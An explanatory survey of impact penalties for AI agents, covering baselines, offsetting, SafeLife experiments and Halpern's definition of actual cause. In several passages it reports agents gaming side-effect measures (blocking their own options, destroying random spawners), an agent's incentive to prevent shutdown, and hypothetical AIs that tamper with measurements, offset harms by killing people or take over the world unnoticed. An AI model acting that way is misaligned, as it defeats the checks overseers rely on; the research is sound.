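Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 10. When the agent opens the door, the vase breaks in the rollout, and the agent receives the penalty. So far the stepwise inaction baseline has worked as intended. But the agent is now outside with the door open, and in the new baseline, where it does nothing from here on, the vase breaks. If it walks away, the outcome matches that baseline and adds no penalty. If it closes the door, the vase survives, but the first penalty remains. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent may receive another penalty of 10, because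 it has prevented what would have happened by default.

Krakovna has also described an agent that drives along a straight road from A to B and earns a reward for arriving. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent does something, so the no-op carries it toward B. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts the collision, and the agent receives the penalty then. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so running the light adds no further penalty, and braking may add one because it changes the outcome.

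In both cases, the stepwise inaction baseline counts the agent's own effect as background change one step after the agent sets it in motion. The vase would be safe if the agent had never opened the door, but the baseline compares the agent's action only with doing nothing now, which would not save the vase. The agent does receive one penalty for the damage, which may discourage it from opening the door. But if the task requires an open door, the agent can't avoid the penalty, and after receiving it has no reason left to prevent the damage.

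The inaction baseline handles both cases correctly. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the door would be shut and the car would be standing at A, so the vase would be whole and the pedestrian unhurt. An agent that leaves the door open incurs a penalty for the broken vase for as long as the comparison continues, and closing the door avoids this.

### When an agent should undo its own work

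Closing the door and braking after accelerating are both offsetting, as is putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the first two from the third by whether the effect being undone is part of the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, whereas saving the vase was the purpose of the other task. The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, and the inaction baseline allows both.

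They recommend combining the inaction baseline with a different task reward. The designer should be able to describe the completed task, so the agent can be rewarded in every state where the task remains done, instead of at the moment of completion. In the simplified example, the agent could earn 3 for each step at which the vase is whole and off the belt, instead of the single reward of 50. Leaving the vase off the belt from step 2 to step 20 would then earn 19 × 3 − 19 = 38. Putting it back at step 3 would earn 3 − 3 = 0.

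Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. First, states in which the task is done can still contain side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the damage. Second, many tasks have no end point, and the agent earns reward bit by bit. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. The third objection seems the most serious, because with the single reward the agent had no such reason once it had saved the vase.

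When rewards are rare and come only for completing something, the designer can keep the single reward and restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns it. After the agent rescues the vase, the new baseline is a world in which the vase is off the belt and the agent does nothing. The vase stays whole in that world, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone. In the door example, the agent earns its reward only at the store, so until then the baseline is still the shut house and the agent has a reason to close the door. Inaction rollouts are still necessary at each restart, because otherwise the agent could set something in motion just before the reward without ever being penalized for it.

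Naiff and Goel think an agent should usually reverse short-term disruption such as an open door, but that reversing something it did long ago can cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on it. As a compromise, the agent could choose its actions for a limited period and compare the result with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the period began. It would then have a reason to clean up within the period but not to reverse older changes. However, it would miss delayed effects that appear after the period ends.

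A causal model could distinguish these cases more directly. Lindner and colleagues suggest that if the designer has a graph of what depends on what, the consequences of the task are the variables that depend on the goal. The agent should leave those alone and remain free to undo everything else. The vase being intact depends on the rescue, so the agent should not break it. The door being open does not depend on reaching the store, so the agent may close it. This fits the distinction well, but it requires someone to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks without a definite goal state.

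### Agents that restrict their own future choices

Another weakness of a penalty based on what the agent could achieve is that the agent can change the comparison. Stuart Armstrong argues from this that such penalties make an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it has reason to limit what its later self can do.

In his example, a robot in a gridworld earns r for reaching a blue button eight steps away. The only auxiliary reward function gives p for reaching a red button, which is seven steps from where the robot starts. The direct route to the blue button takes the robot within three steps of the red one, then back to a distance of seven. Approaching the red button increases what the robot could earn under the auxiliary function, and moving away decreases it. The robot is penalized p(γ³ − γ⁷) for each of these changes.

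Now suppose the robot can, without using a turn, block itself from moving south for 31 turns. It needs to go south to reach the red button, so the earliest it could get there is after 34 steps. It receives a single penalty of p(γ⁷ − γ³⁴) for this loss of ability. From then on, walking toward the blue button doesn't change how soon it could reach the red one, so it receives no further penalty.

With γ = 0.9, r = 2 and p = 1, the results are:

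- Walking directly earns 2 × 0.9⁸ − 2 × (0.9³ − 0.9⁷) ≈ 0.36.
- Blocking itself first earns 2 × 0.9⁸ − (0.9⁷ − 0.9³⁴) ≈ 0.41.

The robot therefore gives up the ability to go south, where it never intended to go, only to change what it *could* have done. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the numbers, but the incentive isn't unique to the stepwise inaction baseline. With the inaction or starting-state baseline, the comparison robot stays seven steps from the red button, and the real robot would benefit from making sure it could never get there sooner.

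One reply is that the inconsistency comes from leaving the block out of the description of the world. If the state records whether the robot has blocked itself, the robot's preferences become consistent over time. But the reward then depends on whether the robot has blocked itself, which the designer didn't want either. Blocking itself lowers the robot's measured impact without changing its route or its effects on the world along the way.

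### What counts as doing nothing

All of these comparisons assume that inaction has a clear meaning. In gridworlds it does, because the designer adds a no-op to the list of actions. Inaction is a less useful comparison for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that an agent that spills coffee in the car would receive no penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say this is hard to define without reference to the task.

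Using inaction from the first step as the comparison doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, so doing nothing from the first step also ends in a crash. Someone also has to choose the first step, which is obvious in a gridworld episode but not for a person or a system that has been running for years.

Doing nothing can also differ from not being there. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed an early version of the inaction baseline, defined as a world in which nobody ever switches the agent on. Later researchers mostly replaced this with a world in which the agent is present but takes no-ops. Suppose a shop assistant used to catch vases at the end of the belt but stopped watching when the robot arrived, and the robot now rescues a vase. The vase would have broken if the robot had taken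 no-ops, so the robot appears to have saved it. But if nobody had installed the robot, the assistant would have caught the vase, so by the 2017 definition the rescue made no difference.

Tong and colleagues used the stepwise inaction baseline in their 2025 experiments, which tested whether an agent would rescue a person trapped in a vat. They rejected the starting state as a baseline because it would penalize changes the agent did not cause, and they rejected inaction from the start because the penalty for one action can keep accumulating. Their penalty compares each action with a no-op and counts only losses, without inaction rollouts. This is reasonable in their gridworld, where a vat breaks as soon as the agent smashes it and the trapped person doesn't move, but it would be less suitable for an agent that could leave a door open.

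*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to systems such as coding agents. It replaces the auxiliary reward functions with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a baseline action in the same state. The baseline can be doing nothing, but it can also be the action that does the least harm by some known measure, or the one on which the overseers' scores vary least. On the winding road, the baseline could be staying in the lane.

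This flexibility matters because Overman and Bayati also use the baseline action as a fallback. When the weight on the penalty is high enough, the agent always takes the baseline action, and their limit on the rate of bad outcomes relies on that action being safe. The baseline therefore no longer represents only what would have happened anyway. A lane-keeping baseline gives the agent a safe fallback, but comparing an action with lane-keeping doesn't measure what the agent changed relative to a world without it.

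Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, return to using the world in which nobody deploys the agent as the baseline. They add a separate set of transition probabilities, P_∅, for how that world changes, including through what people continue to do. The baseline value is the expected total reward in that world, according to the designer's true preferences, and an agent that achieves less has made things worse. Because they compare how good the two worlds are rather than how much they differ, the agent gets credit for saving a vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

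Marklund and colleagues intend this as a definition for theoretical analysis, not as a penalty to train with. The probabilities in P_∅ would be hard to learn from the agent's own experience, because it can never observe the shop as it would be if nobody had installed the agent. It can learn what a no-op does by trying one, as the agents in the 2020 restaurant did.

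## A close election and the Game of Life: measuring impact in random and chaotic worlds

The vases and sushi in the gridworlds travel on fixed belts, so a single simulation of the agent doing nothing shows what would have happened without it. Elections and weather are less predictable. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, and partly because of this, the voter chooses Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins.

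The breakfast passes the but-for test, and a country under Alice may look very different from one under Bob. But Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call this high impact, because many minor events could have swung an election that close. They ask instead what someone could have predicted from knowing that the AI was active.

### When every action changes everything

Every action moves some particles, and in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, tiny differences grow until the futures with and without the action have little in common. A penalty that compares the actual world with one specific world without the AI will therefore be large whatever the AI does.

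Lindner and colleagues expect such a penalty to make an agent do nothing. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, warns instead that if a butterfly would have rearranged the whole atmosphere anyway, the agent may as well rearrange it to its own liking, for example by steering a hurricane. The same penalty can have either effect, depending on its weight. If the agent can avoid the penalty only by doing nothing, a heavy weight makes it do nothing. Once the weight is low enough for the agent to act, crossing a room and steering a hurricane incur the same penalty, so the penalty no longer influences which action it takes.

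Lindner and colleagues add that this matters most for typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for almost any task. If only firing a weapon sets off large changes, a penalty that stops the agent from firing does little harm.

### Comparing probabilities instead of worlds

Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing two probability distributions over future worlds, one given that the AI was switched on (X) and the other given that it was not (¬X).

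A conditional probability makes sense only if its condition could occur, so there must be some chance that the AI stays off (¬X). The designers therefore send the start signal along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. They can make this chance as small as they like, because the probability of an event given ¬X doesn't depend on how likely ¬X is.

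The two sets of worlds can't match exactly, since one contains a running AI and the other doesn't. The designers therefore describe each world only by a long list of features and treat worlds with the same values as equivalent. Armstrong and Levinstein call this coarse graining. Their examples of features include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference in probability for any combination of values:

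R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here V_w is the list of feature values in world w. Suppose the only feature is the winner of the election, and Alice has an even chance of winning with or without the AI. Then R = |0.5 − 0.5| = 0, even if the breakfast determines who wins.

Armstrong explained in an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, that one must estimate each probability before subtracting. Suppose the AI's activity moves a hurricane from one unknown place to another. Someone who compares the worlds pair by pair knows that they differ greatly, even without knowing where either hurricane strikes. But if each place is as likely to be hit with the AI as without it, the two distributions are the same. In the election, if the breakfast changes the winner half the time, the pairwise comparison gives an expected difference of 0.5, while the difference in probabilities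 is 0. Equal probabilities can hide individual effects, which is what Armstrong and Levinstein want in this case.

Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but note that a counterfactual version might better measure what X causes, as opposed to what it is evidence of. For example, if engineers switched the AI on only in calm weather, X would be evidence of calm weather without causing it. The noisy wire largely removes this problem because the gas interrupts the signal at random, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a treatment in a trial. But if the signal fails, the engineers will probably notice and try again, so the world without the AI will soon contain one. Armstrong and Levinstein leave this problem to other techniques. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't tell whether it is running and change their behavior in response.

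### What the list of features leaves out

If only a few features are measured, an AI could change almost everything else. In the earlier post, Armstrong concedes that it could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping every country's GDP and the number of funny cat pictures people view about the same. It could also tamper with the measurements. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want millions or billions of varied features. They accept that an AI that already controls the world could set all of them to any value, so the features have to restrain it before it gains that control.

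Some features have to be left off the list, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. It would reveal whether the AI was running, so it would always produce a large penalty. The whole county's consumption is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from random variation.

The maximum in the formula works badly when the list of features is long. Suppose there are ten independent features, each with two equally likely values, and one feature is the winner of the election. Each of the 1,024 possible combinations has a probability of 1/1,024. If the AI rigs the election for Alice and changes nothing else, half of the combinations become twice as likely and the others become impossible. Each probability changes by 1/1,024, so R is only about 0.001, and every further random feature halves it. Adding up the differences instead gives 1, out of a possible 2, however many such features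 there are, so a sum seems necessary with billions of features. Armstrong's earlier post used a sum of this kind, and the later paper allows for "softer" versions of the maximum.

Random variation can also hide harm. Arbital asks whether an agent judged by its foreseeable impact could release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Suppose the poison kills ten people in a city of a million. Each resident's risk rises by 1 in 100,000, which barely affects a feature that records whether a particular person dies. Total deaths rise by ten, but in a city that size they vary by more than that from year to year. The agent still caused the ten deaths, just as it would have if it had chosen the victims.

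Arbital also describes undesirable ways an AI could keep the features steady. One is offsetting, in which an AI that cures cancer kills enough people to hold the death rate at its old level. An AI could also set up a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly objected that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects.

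Comparing probabilities weakens the objection about butterfly effects. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that chaos can make a system's exact behavior impossible for any intelligence to predict, but the statistics of its motion may still be predictable. If a small disturbance changes next year's storms but not how likely storms are, the AI has no difference to cancel. The objection about death rates still stands, because a cure for cancer changes them predictably.

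### The same breakfast from a better forecaster

Now suppose the AI can tell that apricots will produce a vote for Alice and that one vote will decide the election. The probability that Alice wins rises from 0.5 to 1 and R becomes 0.5, even though the breakfast and the result may be the same as before. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this helpful because it separates small inadvertent impacts from larger deliberate ones. A commenter on the post *You can't predict a game of pinball* points out that the sensitivity that makes unstable systems hard to predict also gives power to an agent that can control them, which is a reason to worry about deliberate impacts.

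This brings the measure closer to blame than to causation because, like Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, it depends on what the agent knew. But Chockler and Halpern can also ask what the agent should have known, whereas R uses whatever probabilities the AI calculates, so an AI that forecasts carelessly gets a lower penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein list the related problem that the AI might modify the part of itself that estimates the probabilities.

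Lindner and colleagues point out that better forecasting also has a drawback. An agent that can trace the detailed consequences of each step will find more effects it would be penalized for, and may stop acting. They advise against limiting its foresight, because the agent needs it to avoid side effects.

### Random life on a grid

Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a world in which researchers can measure an agent's effects against random background change. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes alive, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and all others stay as they are. These rules can produce still patterns, repeating ones and chaotic growth.

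Wainwright and Eckersley added an agent that can move and create or destroy adjacent cells. Depending on the level, it earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue target area or one point for each red cell it removes. It earns another point for reaching the exit. Green patterns earn nothing, and a careful agent should leave them alone. The cells around the agent neither come alive nor die while it is there, so walking past a changing pattern can alter how it develops.

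Some levels also contain spawners, which create living yellow cells at random, so two runs will differ even with no agent on the board. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore use a distribution of states as the baseline. If an episode lasts t steps, they run a copy of the starting board for t steps without the agent and then collect the next 1,000 states. They also continue running the board that the agent left behind and collect 1,000 states from it. For each collection, they calculate how often each square contains a cell of a given color.

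Each collection comes from a single run, so it shows how the board varies over time, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind a distribution over how the board might have turned out if chance had gone differently. The two distributions agree if the run eventually passes through all the typical states, a property called ergodicity. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that this is approximately true because patterns in SafeLife either settle down or keep regrowing within far fewer than 1,000 steps. Ergodicity would fail on a board that could settle permanently into either of two patterns, because one run would show only one of them.

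The deviation measure is the earth-mover distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, applied here to the average density of cells. Moving one cell's worth of density by d squares adds tanh(d/5) to the work, which is about 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and 0.96 for ten. Creating or removing a cell adds 1, so moving a pattern slightly counts for much less than destroying it.

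Dividing by the number of cells of that color in the baseline gives the final score. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh give the example of a board with seven green cells. The agent places a cell next to a stable green structure, which then collapses, and the score is 4/7, or about 0.57. Destroying every green cell gives 1, and an agent that makes green cells multiply can score above 1.

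### An agent that touches nothing

On a board without spawners, two runs without the agent are identical, so an agent that does nothing scores 0. With spawners, the same agent scores about 0.1 on the yellow cells because the two collections differ by chance. A given square might contain a living cell in 49% of one collection and 52% of the other, and these gaps add up across the board.

This noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sampled states. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 would take a hundred times as many samples, or 100,000. Averaging over many levels doesn't remove it, because a distance is never negative, so the errors can't cancel. A score of 0.1 on yellow cells is therefore no evidence that the agent did anything. Interpreting the score requires knowing the score for two runs without the agent.

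### The agents that destroyed the spawners

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty that takes away λ whenever a cell changes from its starting value and gives λ back if the agent restores the cell. They chose this penalty because it doesn't require simulating the world without the agent. They developed the environment at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, whose *Introducing SafeLife* describes the penalty as an easy way to measure side effects but not a good one.

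They then tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels per task. The table gives average results for penalties up to 1.5, with task performance shown as a share of the maximum. Individual results varied widely.

| Task | λ | Task performance | Effect on green | Effect on yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
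| | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove patterns, static | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | – |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
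| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On static levels, where only the agent changes anything, the penalty works reasonably well. With λ at 1.0, agents removing patterns did about 30% less damage to green cells and lost little performance. Longer training doesn't replace a penalty. When Burden and colleagues trained agents without one on static creation levels, the agents' side-effect scores did not consistently improve between 5 million and 30 million training steps.

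On the removal levels with spawners, the agents without a penalty have a yellow score of 0.09, which is noise. With λ at 0.5, the score rises to 0.91 and the average episode lasts 988 steps instead of 131. Each new yellow cell is a departure from the starting state, so the agent destroys the spawners before turning to its task. This is interference, as with the sushi, but here the agent wipes out almost all of the random growth. With λ at 1.5, the yellow score is back near the noise level, but the agent's task performance is only 0.01, so it has probably done almost nothing. The agents creating patterns, however, leave the yellow cells alone until λ reaches 1.5.

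SafeLife's official safety score counts only green cells, so it rates the agent that destroyed the spawners as slightly safer than the agent with no penalty (0.23 against 0.28). The destruction shows up only in the yellow column, which Wainwright and Eckersley reported separately.

### Penalties that allow for chance

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues took up Armstrong and Levinstein's idea and called for penalties that compare p(s_t | A), the probability of each state given the agent's actions A, with p(s_t | B), its probability given the baseline actions B. Both probabilities would average over all outside disturbances, so the penalty would no longer treat the weather as the agent's effect. They knew of no penalty that did this at the time.

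SafeLife's measure comes close, but Wainwright and Eckersley use it only for testing, because it takes a full simulation to calculate and an agent trained on it might learn to satisfy the test without learning to avoid side effects in general. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) includes a theoretical version of the inaction baseline that averages over the states an agent would visit if it did nothing from the start, so that one unusual run doesn't determine the result.

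Attainable utility preservation already allows for chance to some extent, because it compares expected rewards, which average over what SafeLife's spawners might do. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried the method in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Random reward functions over billions of states would have been too hard to learn, so they trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward.

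On creation levels with spawners, their agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. On the three kinds of static level, the agent with the starting-state penalty prevented side effects at least as well but generally earned less reward. These results come from the levels the agents trained on. The side-effect score again covered only green cells, so it doesn't show whether the agent left the spawners alone.

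In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained one agent only to avoid side effects, then penalized a second agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from the first. On removal levels with random change, an agent with an ordinary impact penalty caused few side effects but never learned the task, while all the agents paired with a safe agent learned it. The safe agent could even be trained on static levels. However, this method compares distributions over actions, not over states of the world, so it can restrain an agent without establishing what the agent caused.

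Armstrong and Levinstein warned that there may be no safe setting between a penalty that stops an agent from acting and one that fails to restrain it. Weights & Biases, which hosts the SafeLife leaderboard, describes something similar in *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*. On removal levels with spawners, the size of the penalty made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Performance then dropped quickly, and side effects fell only after that. On creation levels with spawners, every agent had a lower combined score for performance and safety than one that did nothing.

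SafeLife also has a counterpart to the apricots. In its navigation levels, the agent can reach the exit through random yellow growth or through fragile, repeating green patterns. Walking through the yellow growth may change every later state, but new growth soon fills the agent's path and the distribution stays the same. The agent can permanently destroy the green patterns by walking through them. In Wainwright and Eckersley's experiments, a starting-state penalty of only 0.1 per cell cut the share of agents reaching the exit from 64% to 6.7%, without reducing the damage to green cells. Weights & Biases tried a range of penalties, and none of the agents reliably learned to take the yellow route.

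## Rock throwers and forest fires: causing what would have happened anyway

An inaction baseline may show almost no effect even when the agent plainly produced the outcome, if something else was about to produce the same one. The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw is just as accurate, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

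In preemption, one cause brings about an outcome that a second was about to bring about. For example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock would have. Her throw seems to be the cause, but it fails the but-for test because the bottle would have shattered without it. Billy's throw fails too, so by this test neither throw caused the bottle to shatter.

The test also fails in cases of overdetermination, in which two causes, each sufficient alone, operate together. An arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. Either the match or the lightning would have burned the forest without the other, so neither passes the test. Since neither took effect first, there is no obvious reason to pick one over the other as the cause.

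Most modern theories of actual causation go back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 based causation on claims of the form "if A had not happened, B would not have happened". This is true if B doesn't happen in the possible world most like ours in which A doesn't happen. To deal with preemption, Lewis let one event cause another through a chain of events, each depending on the one before. This works if Billy drops his rock when he sees Suzy throw. The shattering then depends on her rock's flight, and the flight depends on her throw. But if both rocks are in the air, the shattering doesn't depend on the flight of Suzy's rock, because Billy's is right behind it.

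Following a chain of causes can also identify implausible causes. Halpern discusses a case in which Billy is in the hospital with a serious but nonfatal disease. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor does not. A second dose would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor not to treat Billy, and that kept him alive. But Monday's treatment did not keep him alive, since without it he would have survived Monday and received his single dose on Tuesday.

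### Halpern's definition, line by line

Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015, starting from how people argue about cases like the bottle, where they point out that Suzy's rock hit it and Billy's did not. The 2015 definition therefore lets us keep some facts as they actually were while we imagine that the suspected cause did not happen.

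Take a causal model M and let u be the values of its exogenous variables. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and another value x′ of X, such that φ does not happen if we set X to x′ and hold W at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

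X can be one variable or several together. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is still a cause. AC3 removes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a match was a cause of a fire, dropping the match and sneezing would be a cause too.

The model of the rocks needs five variables, each 0 or 1. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw. SH records whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle, BH whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact, and BS whether the bottle shatters. Three equations connect them:

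SH = ST

BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw meets AC1 because she threw and the bottle shattered. For AC2, let W contain only BH, which was actually 0. If we set ST to 0 and hold BH at 0, the bottle stays whole. AC3 holds because her throw is a single variable with no smaller part to test. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause.

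Billy's throw meets AC1 but not AC2. If we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle, and the bottle shatters whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The two throws together meet AC2, but AC3 rules them out because Suzy's throw meets AC2 by itself.

The argument that Suzy caused the bottle to break relies on an odd situation in which Billy throws, nothing is in the way, and his perfectly accurate rock misses. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this contradicts the story and might be unreasonable to consider. But the situation doesn't have to be likely, because its purpose is to switch off the backup and so isolate the process that actually broke the bottle.

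The result also depends on having a variable for whose rock hit. With only ST, BT and BS in the model, Suzy and Billy play identical roles, so no definition could distinguish them. Halpern compares this to evidence in court, where a lawyer might point to the side on which a bullet entered to show which gunman killed the victim. The equation for BH assumes that Suzy's rock arrives first, which may seem to build the answer into the model. Halpern replies that the exogenous variables can determine who hits first, or the model can record the bottle's state at each moment, and the analysis gives the same result.

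### The earlier versions and the fire

The 2001 and 2005 versions let us change other facts as well as hold them fixed. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we could suppose that Billy didn't throw, so that whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy. The same reasoning would also make Billy's throw a cause, so both versions add a second requirement. When we restore the suspected cause, the outcome must return, even if we reset other variables on the path between them to their actual values. If Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, but BH keeps its actual value of 0, the bottle doesn't break, so Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause.

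The 2005 version tightened this requirement after a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In the example, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. The 2001 version counted A's loading as a cause because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C hadn't. Under the 2005 version, the outcome must return when we restore the suspected cause, even if we make only some of the other imagined changes. If we remove C's shot but still have B not shoot, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading is no longer a cause. The 2015 version reaches the same result more simply, because it doesn't let us suppose that B shot.

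The 2001, 2005 and 2015 versions disagree about the forest fire. Under the first two, the match and the lightning are each a cause, because the fire depends on either one if we suppose that the other didn't happen. The 2015 version doesn't allow that supposition. Both have to change for the forest to survive, so the cause is the match and the lightning together, and each is only part of it. If the wood was so wet that the fire needed both, each passes the but-for test and is a cause in its own right under all three versions. The 2015 version therefore distinguishes between these two fires, which the earlier versions treat alike.

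This matters when several agents contribute to one outcome. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, the two companies together are the cause under the 2015 version. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under that version, because only A dumped enough to kill the fish. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause in the last case if A could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms instead of 100. Halpern isn't sure what the right answer is, but notes that the law would typically call B a contributing cause.

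### A vase smashed one step early

Suppose that in a 20-step episode, a conveyor belt will carry a vase to its end and break it at step 4, but an agent smashes the vase at step 3. If the penalty is 1 for every step at which the vase's condition differs from the inaction baseline, the agent's total penalty is 1. Smashing a vase that stood safely on a shelf at step 3 would bring a penalty of 18. The stepwise inaction baseline, with inaction rollouts and a discount factor of 0.99, makes the relative penalty even smaller. Smashing the vase on the belt then brings 1% of the penalty for smashing the one on the shelf.

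The causal model has the same structure as the one for the rocks, with the agent in Suzy's place and the belt in Billy's:

BELT BREAKS IT = 1 − SMASH

VASE BROKEN = max(SMASH, BELT BREAKS IT)

The agent smashed the vase, so the belt never broke it. If we set SMASH to 0 and hold BELT BREAKS IT at its actual value of 0, the vase survives. The agent's action is therefore an actual cause of the breakage.

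The baseline measures how much difference the agent made, which here was one step of the vase's existence. The definition identifies what broke the vase, but it gives only a yes or a no, so it can't set the size of a penalty. An agent penalized in full for everything it actually caused would get the same penalty for hastening a loss by a second as for destroying something that would have lasted for years.

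However, the small penalty is fair only if the forecast is right. If a shop assistant would have caught the vase but the agent's model leaves the assistant out, the agent destroys something that would have survived and receives almost no penalty. An inspector who knew that the agent was the actual cause would at least know where to look.

### Standing by

Suppose the agent stands next to the belt and could easily lift the vase off, but lets it break. The outcome is identical to the inaction baseline, so the penalty is zero. But in a causal model with a variable for whether the agent rescues the vase, the omission is a but-for cause of the breakage, and therefore a cause under every version of the definition.

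But the same is true of everyone else in the shop who could have reached the belt. Halpern gives the example of a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to Billy and forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have given him the medicine, so if the model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 omissions are causes of his still being sick. The modeler can leave the other doctors out, just as a model of a forest fire usually leaves out the oxygen. The assigned doctor's omission is then the only one that counts as a cause, as expected, but only because the modeler had already decided which doctors to include.

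Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock add a ranking of worlds by how normal they are, where a world is a complete assignment of values to the variables. Something counts as a cause only if the world used to show that the outcome depends on it is at least as normal as the actual world. In the hospital, doctors typically treat only the patients assigned to them. A world in which Billy's own doctor treats him is more normal than the actual one, so that doctor's omission is a cause. The other 99 omissions are not causes, because a world in which some other doctor steps in is less normal than the actual one.

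For the agent at the belt, the ranking depends on the agent's job. If its job is to catch vases, a world in which it catches this one is more normal than the actual world, so its failure to catch it is a cause. If its job is to wash windows, the designer may rank the world with the rescue as less normal, and then the failure is not a cause. The result depends on the ranking, just as a baseline depends on the choice of a default action.

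Normality also addresses a problem that equations alone can't solve. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. The equations are the same, so a definition based only on equations must treat the antidote as it treats the match. The antidote is a cause of survival under the 2005 version and part of a cause under the 2015 version, but most people would say it did nothing. If poisoning is abnormal, the world with poison and no antidote is not at least as normal as the actual one, so it can't be used to show that the antidote was a cause. Similarly, an agent should get no credit for guarding a vase against a threat that never existed.

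### Does normality bring in the answer?

A modeler who wants to deny that A caused B can rank the actual world as more normal than every world that would show that B depends on A. Halpern concedes that this gives the modeler a lot of freedom and makes it harder to defend a particular model. He replies that psychologists have found regularities in what people treat as normal, which depends partly on how often something happens, whether it is morally right and whether it follows an agreed convention.

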